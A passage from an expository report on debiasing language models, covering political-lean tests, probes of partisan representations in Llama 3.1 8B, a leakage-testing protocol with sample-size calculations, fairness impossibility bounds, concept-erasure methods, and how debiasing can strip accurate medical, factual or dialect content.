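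One explanation is that the left-wing parties more often recommended change. A model that tends to reject any change would then disagree with them even if it had no political lean. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. The two tests also covered different policies and offered different answer options, since Smartvote allows "rather yes" and "rather no". The results therefore don't establish that the models are centrist, but they make it hard to treat a questionnaire score as a general measure of a model's politics.

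If a model is already centrist on concrete proposals, debiasing it by pushing it to the right until its questionnaire score reaches the centre might therefore leave it right of centre on those proposals. Answers can also change with the language of the test. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four Swiss national languages on 98% of the referendums, but Mistral did so on only 50%.

The test format can also create a lean. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, points out that a questionnaire with only "agree" and "disagree" doesn't let a model give both sides. When Tam instead had Llama 3.1 8B continue unfinished sentences, the instruction-tuned version wrote balanced text on every political subject. Tam suggests that some of the left lean in earlier studies may come from forcing a choice. An open-ended test can hide a lean, because a model that hedges whenever it can will look neutral even if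 it would favour one side when a user demanded an answer.

### Neutral text and partisan internals

Llama 3.1 8B comes in a base version, which only continues text, and an Instruct version, which Meta trained further on examples and preferred answers. Tam also ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through the Instruct version and fitted a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict the writer's party from the model's internal representation. The probe's AUC was 0.935, meaning it would score a randomly chosen Republican tweet higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one 93.5% of the time.

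Tam then placed both versions' representations of 84 unfinished sentences on the probe's scale, where higher scores are more Republican. The base version's scores ran from −0.500 to 1.253 and the Instruct version's from −0.011 to 0.388, a range less than a quarter as wide. The generated text also changed. Given "Medicare for All would", the base version continued with "be a disaster for the American people", while the Instruct version described the proposal without taking a side.

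The narrower range is weaker evidence than the change in the text, because Tam fitted the probe on the Instruct version. Tam acknowledges that the same direction may mean something different inside the base version, so the two ranges may not be comparable. The Instruct version's average score is also a poor guide to its politics. The score of 0.169 is on the Republican side, but about two-thirds of it is a constant that comes from the congressional tweets Tam used to break the score into parts.

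Tam argues that the extra training left partisan knowledge in the model but disconnected it from the model's output. To test this, Tam strengthened internal features associated with partisan rhetoric. With a feature for attacks on Joe Biden strengthened, the base version called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the Instruct version still described them neutrally. But Tam also cites an earlier experiment in which pushing the Instruct version along the whole partisan direction reversed its stance. The connection therefore seems weakened but not completely cut.

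Meta used ordinary alignment training, without an adversary to predict party, so the study doesn't show what adversarial debiasing would do to a model's internals. It covers only one model, and the AUC measures how well the probe classified people's tweets, not Llama's own answers. But it is a clear example of a model that writes balanced text while a probe can still distinguish the parties well from its internals.

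That isn't a fault in itself, since a model needs to represent the parties' differences to explain them. It becomes a problem if the model has to stay neutral after being modified, because anyone who can download the weights can strengthen the partisan direction or retrain the model to use it. Tam also suspects that a user's own politics could make the answers partisan again during a long conversation, but did not test this. Testers should therefore report results for the text and the internals separately.

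### A test protocol

A leakage test should begin with a written claim, such as "an attacker that reads the replies can identify the user's party at most 52% of the time". The tester then collects replies from both the original and debiased generators, using prompts that neither the generator nor its training classifier has seen, with each group equally represented. Replies that share a prompt, name, author or news outlet must all go into either the attacker's training data or its test data. A second test set should come from a different setting, such as medical questions if the first covers work. For politics, the prompts should include questionnaires, open questions, concrete proposals and requests for each side, in every language the system serves.

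The tester should run at least three kinds of attacker on the text: a word-count classifier, which makes it easy to inspect the words it relies on; a fine-tuned language model, which can use word order and context; and a large language model prompted to guess the group. If outsiders will have access to the weights, the tester should also train non-linear attackers on the hidden representations. When the target is conditional parity, each attacker should also receive the permitted variable, and the tester should compare its performance with that of an attacker given only that variable.

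As with λ, the tester should choose the best attacker on one set of texts and report its accuracy on another. Accuracy well below 50% also counts as leakage.

Two controls help interpret the result. The attackers should succeed on the original generator's text, since an attacker that fails there is too weak to show that debiasing worked. They should also score about 50% after the tester shuffles the group labels at random. If they score higher, some training texts have probably ended up in the test data.

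#### Telling 52% from 50%

Near 50%, an accuracy measured on $n$ independent texts has a 95% margin of error of about $1.96\sqrt{0.25/n}$. A margin of 2 points requires 2,401 texts, but a test of that size would often miss an attacker whose true accuracy is 52%. About half the time, luck would put the measured accuracy below 52%, and the interval would include 50%. To detect the leak in four tests out of five, the tester needs

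$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times 0.5+0.84\sqrt{0.52\times 0.48}}{0.02}\right)^2\approx 4{,}900.$$

| Attacker's true accuracy | Texts needed to detect it half the time | Texts needed to detect it four times out of five |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 9,600 | 19,600 |
| 52% | 2,400 | 4,900 |
| 55% | 380 | 780 |
| 60% | 96 | 190 |

These numbers assume that every text is independent. Ten replies to the same prompt resemble one another, so they provide less information than ten replies to different prompts. If the attacker's successes on such replies have a correlation of 0.1, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, from 4,900 to about 9,300. The German study had 1,200 résumés per model but only 30 profiles, and Barrett and colleagues' new sample had 49,600 tweets but only 100 writers. An interval that treated every text as independent would be too narrow for either.

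The whole confidence interval for the classifier's accuracy should stay below the limit in the written claim. An interval that includes 50% doesn't show that the text is free of leakage, because a small enough test will almost always produce one. With a limit of 52%, an accuracy of 50.5% passes on 10,000 independent texts, where the interval runs from 49.5% to 51.5%, but fails on 1,000, where it runs from 47.4% to 53.6%. These intervals don't cover the variation between training runs.

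#### Readers and the quality of each group's text

Human readers should guess the group from a random sample of texts, with the original and debiased versions mixed together and unlabelled. Several people should read each text, and the readers should include members of the groups being tested. The tester should also ask them which words gave the group away and whether those words are objectionable. If the attacking classifiers succeed and the readers fail, the remaining clues may matter little in a chat between a person and a chatbot, but they matter more in hiring, where another program may process the text.

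Finally, the tester should measure the quality of the text separately for each group, before and after debiasing, because an overall average can hide a large loss in one group. If a group receives a tenth of the replies and the share of correct answers falls by 10 percentage points for that group alone, the average falls by only one point. Raters should judge whether each reply is correct, complete and useful given what the person asking needed, and count refusals and missing facts.

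## When hiding the group removes accurate content

When a classifier associates climate change with the left, debiasing penalizes accurate answers about wildfires that mention it. The same can happen with any feature that is more common in one group than another, and these features can have very different causes.

| Feature of a reply | Why it correlates with the group | What its removal costs |
|---|---|---|
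| "A little jealous", about a woman | Prejudice | Nothing |
| "Most nurses are women" | Fact | An accurate answer |
| "He been working there" | Dialect | The user's own way of writing |
| Advice to take a pregnancy test | Medical need | Possibly the user's health |

If all four reveal the group equally well, dropping any one of them reduces the generator's penalty by the same amount. The task loss is supposed to keep the last three in the reply, but it averages over many words, so omitting the pregnancy test may raise it only slightly.

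### The errors that demographic parity forces

For yes-or-no outputs, some of this damage is unavoidable. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved how much. Let $p_a$ be the base rate in group $a$ (the share for whom "yes" is correct), $r_a$ the share who receive a "yes", and $e_a$ the error rate. Each error changes the number of yeses by one, so the error rate is at least the difference between the two shares:

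$$e_a=E\big[|Y-\hat Y|\;\big|\;Z=a\big]\;\ge\;\big|E[Y-\hat Y\mid Z=a]\big|=|p_a-r_a|.$$

Demographic parity makes $r_0$ and $r_1$ equal. Calling the common value $r$ and adding the two groups gives

$$e_0+e_1\;\ge\;|p_0-r|+|r-p_1|\;\ge\;|p_0-p_1|.$$

Suppose 60% of group 0 and 20% of group 1 need a referral to a specialist. The table shows the lowest possible error rates for several values of $r$. The last column is for the case where group 1 makes up a tenth of all users.

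| Share referred in both groups | Errors, group 0 | Errors, group 1 | Sum | Errors among all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 0% | 40 points | 36% |
| 40% | 20% | 20% | 40 points | 20% |
| 60% | 0% | 40% | 40 points | 4% |
| 80% | 20% | 60% | 80 points | 24% |

No algorithm or amount of data can bring the sum of the two groups' error rates below 40 points, so at least one group has an error rate of 20% or more. A trainer who looked only at overall accuracy would choose the third row and report 96%, although 40% of the smaller group would get a referral they didn't need. Allowing the groups' referral rates to differ lowers the bound by the size of the allowed difference, so allowing 10 points lowers it to 30.

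The bound also applies to each yes-or-no fact that a reader can extract from generated text, because if the text is independent of the group, so is every fact in it. It doesn't apply to a joke or a condolence, which has no correct answer to count errors against. Unlike a single yes-or-no answer, a reply can avoid these errors by telling everyone "women should do this and men should do that", which is identical for both groups and accurate for each. This makes replies longer, and it doesn't work when the reply has to describe a particular person.

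Conditional parity avoids the bound because it compares only people who have the same value of the legitimate variable. If that variable is the correct answer, a model that makes no errors meets the target, as in the income example. The variable can also be a symptom. Suppose 75% of group 0 and 25% of group 1 have a symptom, 80% of people with the symptom need a referral, and nobody else does. The base rates are then the same 60% and 20% as before, but among people with the symptom the base rate is 80% in both groups, so the bound is zero. To remove the bound, the variable has to explain the whole difference between the groups. If the base rates among people with the symptom were 90% and 70%, a bound of 20 points would remain.

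Zhao and Gordon recount an earlier theorem that, when base rates differ between groups, an imperfect classifier that satisfies equalized odds can't make positive predictions that are equally reliable for both groups. Suppose the model refers 90% of the people who need a referral and 10% of those who don't, in both groups. A referral is then correct 93% of the time in group 0 and 69% of the time in group 1.

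### A classifier that looks at the wrong feature

The bound describes a model that reaches parity with as little damage as possible. Real training can do worse, because the classifier may be wrong about which features encode the group. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that this happens even in conditions that favour the classifier. The proof assumes a representation in which some numbers hold the unwanted feature and others hold what the task needs. The first set predicts the unwanted feature perfectly, so the classifier gains no accuracy by using the second. It can still use the second set if it is trained to maximise the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example.

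In this invented case, $g$ holds gender and $m$ holds profession.

| Person | $g$ | $m$ | $g+m$ | $m-g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, nurse | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Woman, engineer | 3 | −1 | 2 | −4 |
| Man, engineer | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Man, nurse | −3 | 1 | −2 | 4 |

Gender and profession are unrelated here, and the sign of $g$ is enough to identify gender. A classifier that uses only $g$ has a margin of 1. A classifier that uses $g+m$ also classifies everyone correctly, and training picks it because its margin is larger, at $2/\sqrt2\approx1.41$. Profession increases the margin by helping with the two people nearest the boundary.

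Some removal methods delete whatever direction the classifier found, which leaves $m-g$. The woman who is a nurse and the man who is an engineer now have the same value, so the representation no longer distinguishes their professions. The other two people have values of −4 and 4, so anyone who knows the pattern can still infer their genders.

For adversarial removal, the proof shows only that the unwanted feature can survive. Under similar assumptions, there is a representation that still contains the feature and has a larger margin on the task than a clean representation. Under some further conditions, it also scores better on the combined training objective. The adversary is equally accurate on both representations, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the feature has been removed.

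The proofs use linear models on a frozen representation, but Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments without those restrictions. Adversarial training reduced reliance on the unwanted feature in one of four datasets and made no significant difference in the other three, including one where the feature was race and one where it was gender. They also applied adversarial training to a clean model, one that didn't rely on the unwanted feature, and its reliance rose once training began. Wanted content was lost mainly when directions were deleted repeatedly, which eventually reduced a clean model's accuracy on synthetic text to 50%. These results are stronger evidence that adversarial training leaves bias in place than that it destroys content.

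### What complete erasure costs

A trainer who distrusts adversaries can use a formula instead. The best-known is LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), by Belrose and colleagues. It rests on a result that *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) summarises: a representation hides a group from linear classifiers only when the groups have the same average. If two groups' averages differ by the vector $d$, LEACE replaces each representation $x$ with

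$$x'=x-\frac{d^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{d^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}d}\,d,$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together. The fraction measures how far $x$ lies towards one group, and subtracting that multiple of $d$ makes the averages equal while changing the representations as little as possible. There is no adversary to train and no λ to choose.

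But LEACE leaves nonlinear traces of the group. Suppose a number is always 0 for men, and −1 or 1 equally often for women. The averages are already equal, so LEACE changes nothing, yet checking whether the number is 0 identifies gender every time. *Fundamental Limits* reports that, in tests on synthetic data, LEACE kept much of the useful information but leaked a lot about the group to stronger classifiers.

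Perfect erasure requires that the new representation $X'$ carry no information about the group at all. That is easy to achieve by making every representation the same, so the question is how much else can survive. The limit is

$$I(X';X)\le H(X\mid Z),$$

the uncertainty about the original that remains once the group is known. *Fundamental Limits* hypothesises that reaching this limit requires the groups' distributions to match apart from the labels. Suppose 70% of a clinic's female patients need advice A and 30% need B, while 70% of the men need C and 30% need D. A system could write "the common advice" for A and C, and "the other advice" for B and D. The new text has the same distribution for both sexes, and a reader who knows the patient's sex can recover the original.

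If the men instead split evenly between C and D, no such relabelling works. To have 70% of the men's texts read "the common advice", the system must also give that label to some men who need D. Two in seven of the men with the label then need D, and a reader can't tell which ones. So when base rates are unequal, even a perfect method loses information. Even when relabelling works, it preserves information only in a rather technical sense. Its nearest equivalent in real text is a phrase like "the screening recommended for your sex", which is accurate but leaves the user to find out which screening that is.

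The theory also assumes that the trainer knows each group's exact distribution. On real embeddings, the distributions had to be estimated from samples, so the guarantee no longer applied, although the paper's method still hid the group better than the other methods tested.

#### Accuracy lost step by step

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) measured how much accuracy is lost when the nonlinear traces of a group are removed, in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*. Their method, Obliviator, removes information about a group gradually, and they recorded the best score among ten attackers along the way. One experiment used DeepMoji's representations of tweets to predict whether a tweet was happy or sad, while hiding a race label based on dialect. The columns differ in how closely dialect and mood were related. In the 80% column, 80% of happy tweets were in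 African American English and 80% of sad tweets were in standard English. Each cell gives the accuracy of the mood predictions.

| Attacker's accuracy for race | 50% (unrelated) | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

Hiding race lowered mood accuracy by less than one point when dialect and mood were unrelated, and by almost 15 points when they were closely related. With the strongest skew, the race label can be guessed from a tweet's mood alone 80% of the time, so no representation can reveal mood reliably and also hide race. The loss grew as more of the race signal was removed, from 2 points for reducing the attacker's accuracy to 75% to more than 6 points for reducing it from 65% to 55%.

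The skew came from the researchers' sampling, not from how speakers of either dialect feel. Training a model to hide group membership can therefore remove accurate content when the data is skewed, and balancing the data first would avoid much of that loss.

The loss also depends on the model. When the task was to predict profession from biographies and hide gender, representations from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model lost only a little accuracy, while those from the much smaller BERT lost more. Akbari and colleagues conclude that such a trade-off reflects how a particular model entangles the two features, not necessarily a real-world link between them. The DeepSeek result is encouraging, but it required the correct profession for every training example, and free text rarely has one label that covers everything worth keeping.

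### Facts that sound partisan

A correlation between facts and political sides can affect even training on nonpolitical material. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, to prefer true statements to false ones. They used three model sizes and four datasets, which covered school science, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and everyday knowledge, and removed the few political items they found. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. The left-leaning statements got the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, and larger models usually leaned further left.

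Many political statements express values, which a science quiz can't confirm, so the left-wing lean doesn't show that left-wing opinions are truer. It was especially strong on climate, energy and labour unions, but weakened or reversed on taxes and the death penalty. Differences in wording seemed to explain the lean for only one of the four datasets, and Fulay and colleagues leave the cause open.

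Later work suggests examining the models' earlier training data. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found left-leaning documents 1.66 to 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones in the training datasets it examined. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) also traces such preferences to pretraining. A model might have learned to associate left-leaning prose with factual writing simply because left-leaning prose was more common in its training data.

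Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, draws a much stronger conclusion, that any model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left. His best argument is that some false claims, such as denials of climate change, are more common on the far right, so a model that gave them the same weight as true ones would seem more neutral but be less honest.

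The argument is convincing for questions like these, but it doesn't establish a general left lean. Hagendorff cites the reward-model experiment and suggests that scientific consensus probably explains the result, although the researchers had removed climate questions from the training data. The rest of his case is about values. He points out that AI companies train models to avoid harm and be fair, but not to respect authority or tradition. The companies chose those values, and their choice doesn't make a left-wing answer more accurate.

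#### Less true and harder to classify

An ideological penalty can make a model's answers less honest, whatever the cause of the lean. The table gives invented classifier scores for three answers to "Are people causing global warming?" The penalty is again one bit minus the entropy of the classifier's prediction.

| Answer | Probability of "left" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, mainly by burning fossil fuels. | 80% | 0.28 bits |
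| Possibly, but scientists are evenly divided. | 55% | 0.01 bits |
| No, the warming is natural. | 20% | 0.28 bits |

The accurate answer gets the same penalty as its opposite, and the false balance between them gets almost none. At λ = 1, the generator keeps the accurate answer only if its task loss is at least 0.27 bits lower than the balanced answer's. The same pressure would apply to a fact that right-wing writers mention more often, perhaps that nuclear power causes far fewer deaths than coal for the same amount of energy. False balance misinforms the user, unlike the evasive answers that Phan and colleagues trained their model to avoid, which leave the user uninformed.

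Balance does much less harm on questions of value, where Stray and colleagues found that both sides could approve of it. Trainers therefore have good reason to separate factual questions from value questions before applying the penalty.

Some evidence suggests that attempts to neutralise political text make it less accurate. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Kuo and colleagues in which chatbots editing news articles to remove bias often introduced factual errors or changed the meaning.

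In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) removed the main partisan direction from Llama 3.1 8B's internal representation as the model completed sentences. The model completed "Bernie Sanders represents" with a plain description of his Senate seat and presidential campaign. It continued "Medicare for All would" with the conservative-sounding phrase "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy". When completing a sentence about adding judges to the Supreme Court, it invented a newspaper byline with a real commentator's name and a date. Tam didn't measure accuracy, and the unmodified model may invent bylines too, but the examples show that removing this direction doesn't guarantee neutral or truthful text.

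### Medical advice and dialect

The right advice for sudden pain in the lower abdomen depends on the patient's sex. A woman who could be pregnant needs a pregnancy test, because a pregnancy outside the womb can be fatal. A young man needs to know that the cause may be a twisted testicle, which he can lose within hours. A classifier could identify the patient's sex from either reply. The generator can hide it by giving everyone both warnings or neither, and the adversarial penalty is equally low in both cases.

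Tests on other subjects suggest that the second outcome is a danger. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which have an answer that depends on the group. For example, one asks which group is overrepresented in an occupation, and another asks which headwear an employer may have to accommodate for religious reasons. When three large models were given four different instructions to be unbiased, they did worse in nearly every case on questions where the groups differ. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer after the instruction that neither sex was.

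The effect was larger for value questions than for factual ones, and the study did not cover medicine. It also used instructions rather than adversarial training, but a penalty on revealing the group encourages the same behaviour throughout training, so there is little reason to expect it to do less damage.

Standard fairness tests would probably miss the problem. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 earlier benchmarks and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored 0.95 or higher on two popular benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new questions.

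Someone who writes in African American English and asks for help with a wedding toast may want the toast in the same dialect. A penalty based on dialect-derived race labels would discourage the model from writing it that way. Obliviator lost accuracy on skewed tweets, which shows that removing dialect can also remove information about the speaker's mood. That experiment changed representations, not generated text, so we can't tell from it how much dialect a chatbot would lose. The blog rewriter is a closer comparison because it edited text, and it readily changed this kind of wording, as when it replaced "yeh" to hide a teenager's age.

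### How far exemptions and accuracy checks help

Supporters of the method can reply that these examples all penalise the wrong thing. If the classifier also receives the correct answer, a mention of fossil fuels gives it no further evidence of the writer's side. A trainer can exempt facts on an agreed list, such as medical guidelines, and give no reward to a reply that gets one wrong or leaves it out. Kumar and colleagues similarly recommend applying fairness requirements to a model's predictions instead of its representations, because requirements on predictions are better defined and easier to interpret.

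The reply works well where people can write down the correct content in advance. For example, a pregnancy test belongs in the reference answer for abdominal pain in a woman who could be pregnant, so the penalty no longer discourages recommending one, and an accuracy check can detect its omission. The same is true of laws, official statistics and settled science.

The problem is harder when someone has to decide whether a group difference is relevant. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models make this decision before answering the four value-based sets of questions from the earlier study. This two-step method did best in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and question set, even though one rival method included worked examples from the same set. The models could therefore often recognise relevant differences that they missed when they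 had to judge relevance and answer in one step.

This supports a training procedure that checks for a legitimate difference before applying the penalty. The check will make mistakes. If 200 of 1,000 replies contain a legitimate difference, 800 contain an unfair one, and the check is right 90% of the time, the penalty still falls on 20 good replies and misses 80 unfair ones. Zhang and colleagues found that correcting the first decision sometimes failed to improve the final answer. A blanket instruction to recognise differences is no substitute for the check, because Wang and colleagues found that such prompts also made models assert differences that weren't there.

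For political text, it is hard to agree on which facts to exempt. Nearly all climate scientists agree that humans caused recent warming, but economists disagree about many effects of unions and taxes, so a list of "correct" answers could itself be slanted. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that complete neutrality is unattainable and not always desirable, but worth approximating. It suggests sorting users' questions by type before choosing how to approximate it.

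To hold dialect fixed, the trainer needs self-reported race labels. If the labels are inferred from dialect, the classifier has nothing left to predict once dialect is fixed, so the penalty has no effect.

These measures can prevent much of the damage to checkable facts, but they protect judgments about relevance less well and do little to protect details nobody thought to list. They also shift most of the work from the adversary to the people who write the reference answers. A trainer with good reference answers could reward accuracy directly and use the adversary only for differences in tone and effort.

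### Signs of lost signal

A team can use questions with known answers to check whether debiasing removed bias or accurate content, which a fall in the attacker's accuracy doesn't show. A hypothetical test could include 1,000 questions whose answers depend on the group and 1,000 whose answers don't.

| | Before debiasing | After debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Real differences correctly stated | 700 | 300 |
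| False differences stated | 300 | 50 |

Debiasing removed 250 false differences and 400 real ones from the model's output. Wang and colleagues use two scores that separate these effects. DiffAware, the share of real differences that the model states correctly, fell from 0.70 to 0.30. CtxtAware, the share of the model's stated differences that are real, rose from 0.70 to 0.86, so a team that reported only this score would think the training had gone well.

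Cases that break the usual pattern are also informative. If happy tweets in the training data are mostly in one dialect, the team should measure accuracy on happy tweets in the other. A model that has stopped relying on dialect should improve there, even if its overall accuracy drops slightly. Kumar and colleagues compare accuracy on such cases with that of a model trained on data from one group only:

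$$\text{spuriousness}=\left|1-\frac{\text{accuracy of the tested model}}{\text{accuracy of the one-group model}}\right|.$$

With accuracies of 60% and 80%, the score is 0.25. If debiasing raises the lower accuracy to 76%, the score falls to 0.05, which suggests that debiasing removed bias. If debiasing instead reduces it to 52%, the score rises to 0.35, and the training has either increased reliance on dialect or destroyed information about mood.

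Two further experiments can show why debiasing reduced accuracy. The first is to debias a model that doesn't use the group. Its accuracy should barely change, and a large drop means the procedure is destroying content. The second is to repeat the debiasing on data where the group and the correct answer are unrelated. If most of the loss disappears, as it did for Obliviator, the skew in the original data caused most of it.

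Measures of fluency don't show whether debiasing has removed accurate content. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026), which steers models away from political positions, checks the quality of replies by their length, coherence and variety of vocabulary, but a false reply can score well on all three.

The most direct evidence comes from comparing replies to the same prompts before and after debiasing. Raters who don't know which version is which can list every statement that appears in only one, and a fact-checker can then mark each as true or false and as relevant or not. The training removed bias if the lost statements are mostly insults, stereotypes and errors, but it removed accurate content if they are mostly true and relevant. The fact-checker should also count how many of the lost facts each political side tends to cite, because losing mainly one side's facts gives the generator a new slant.
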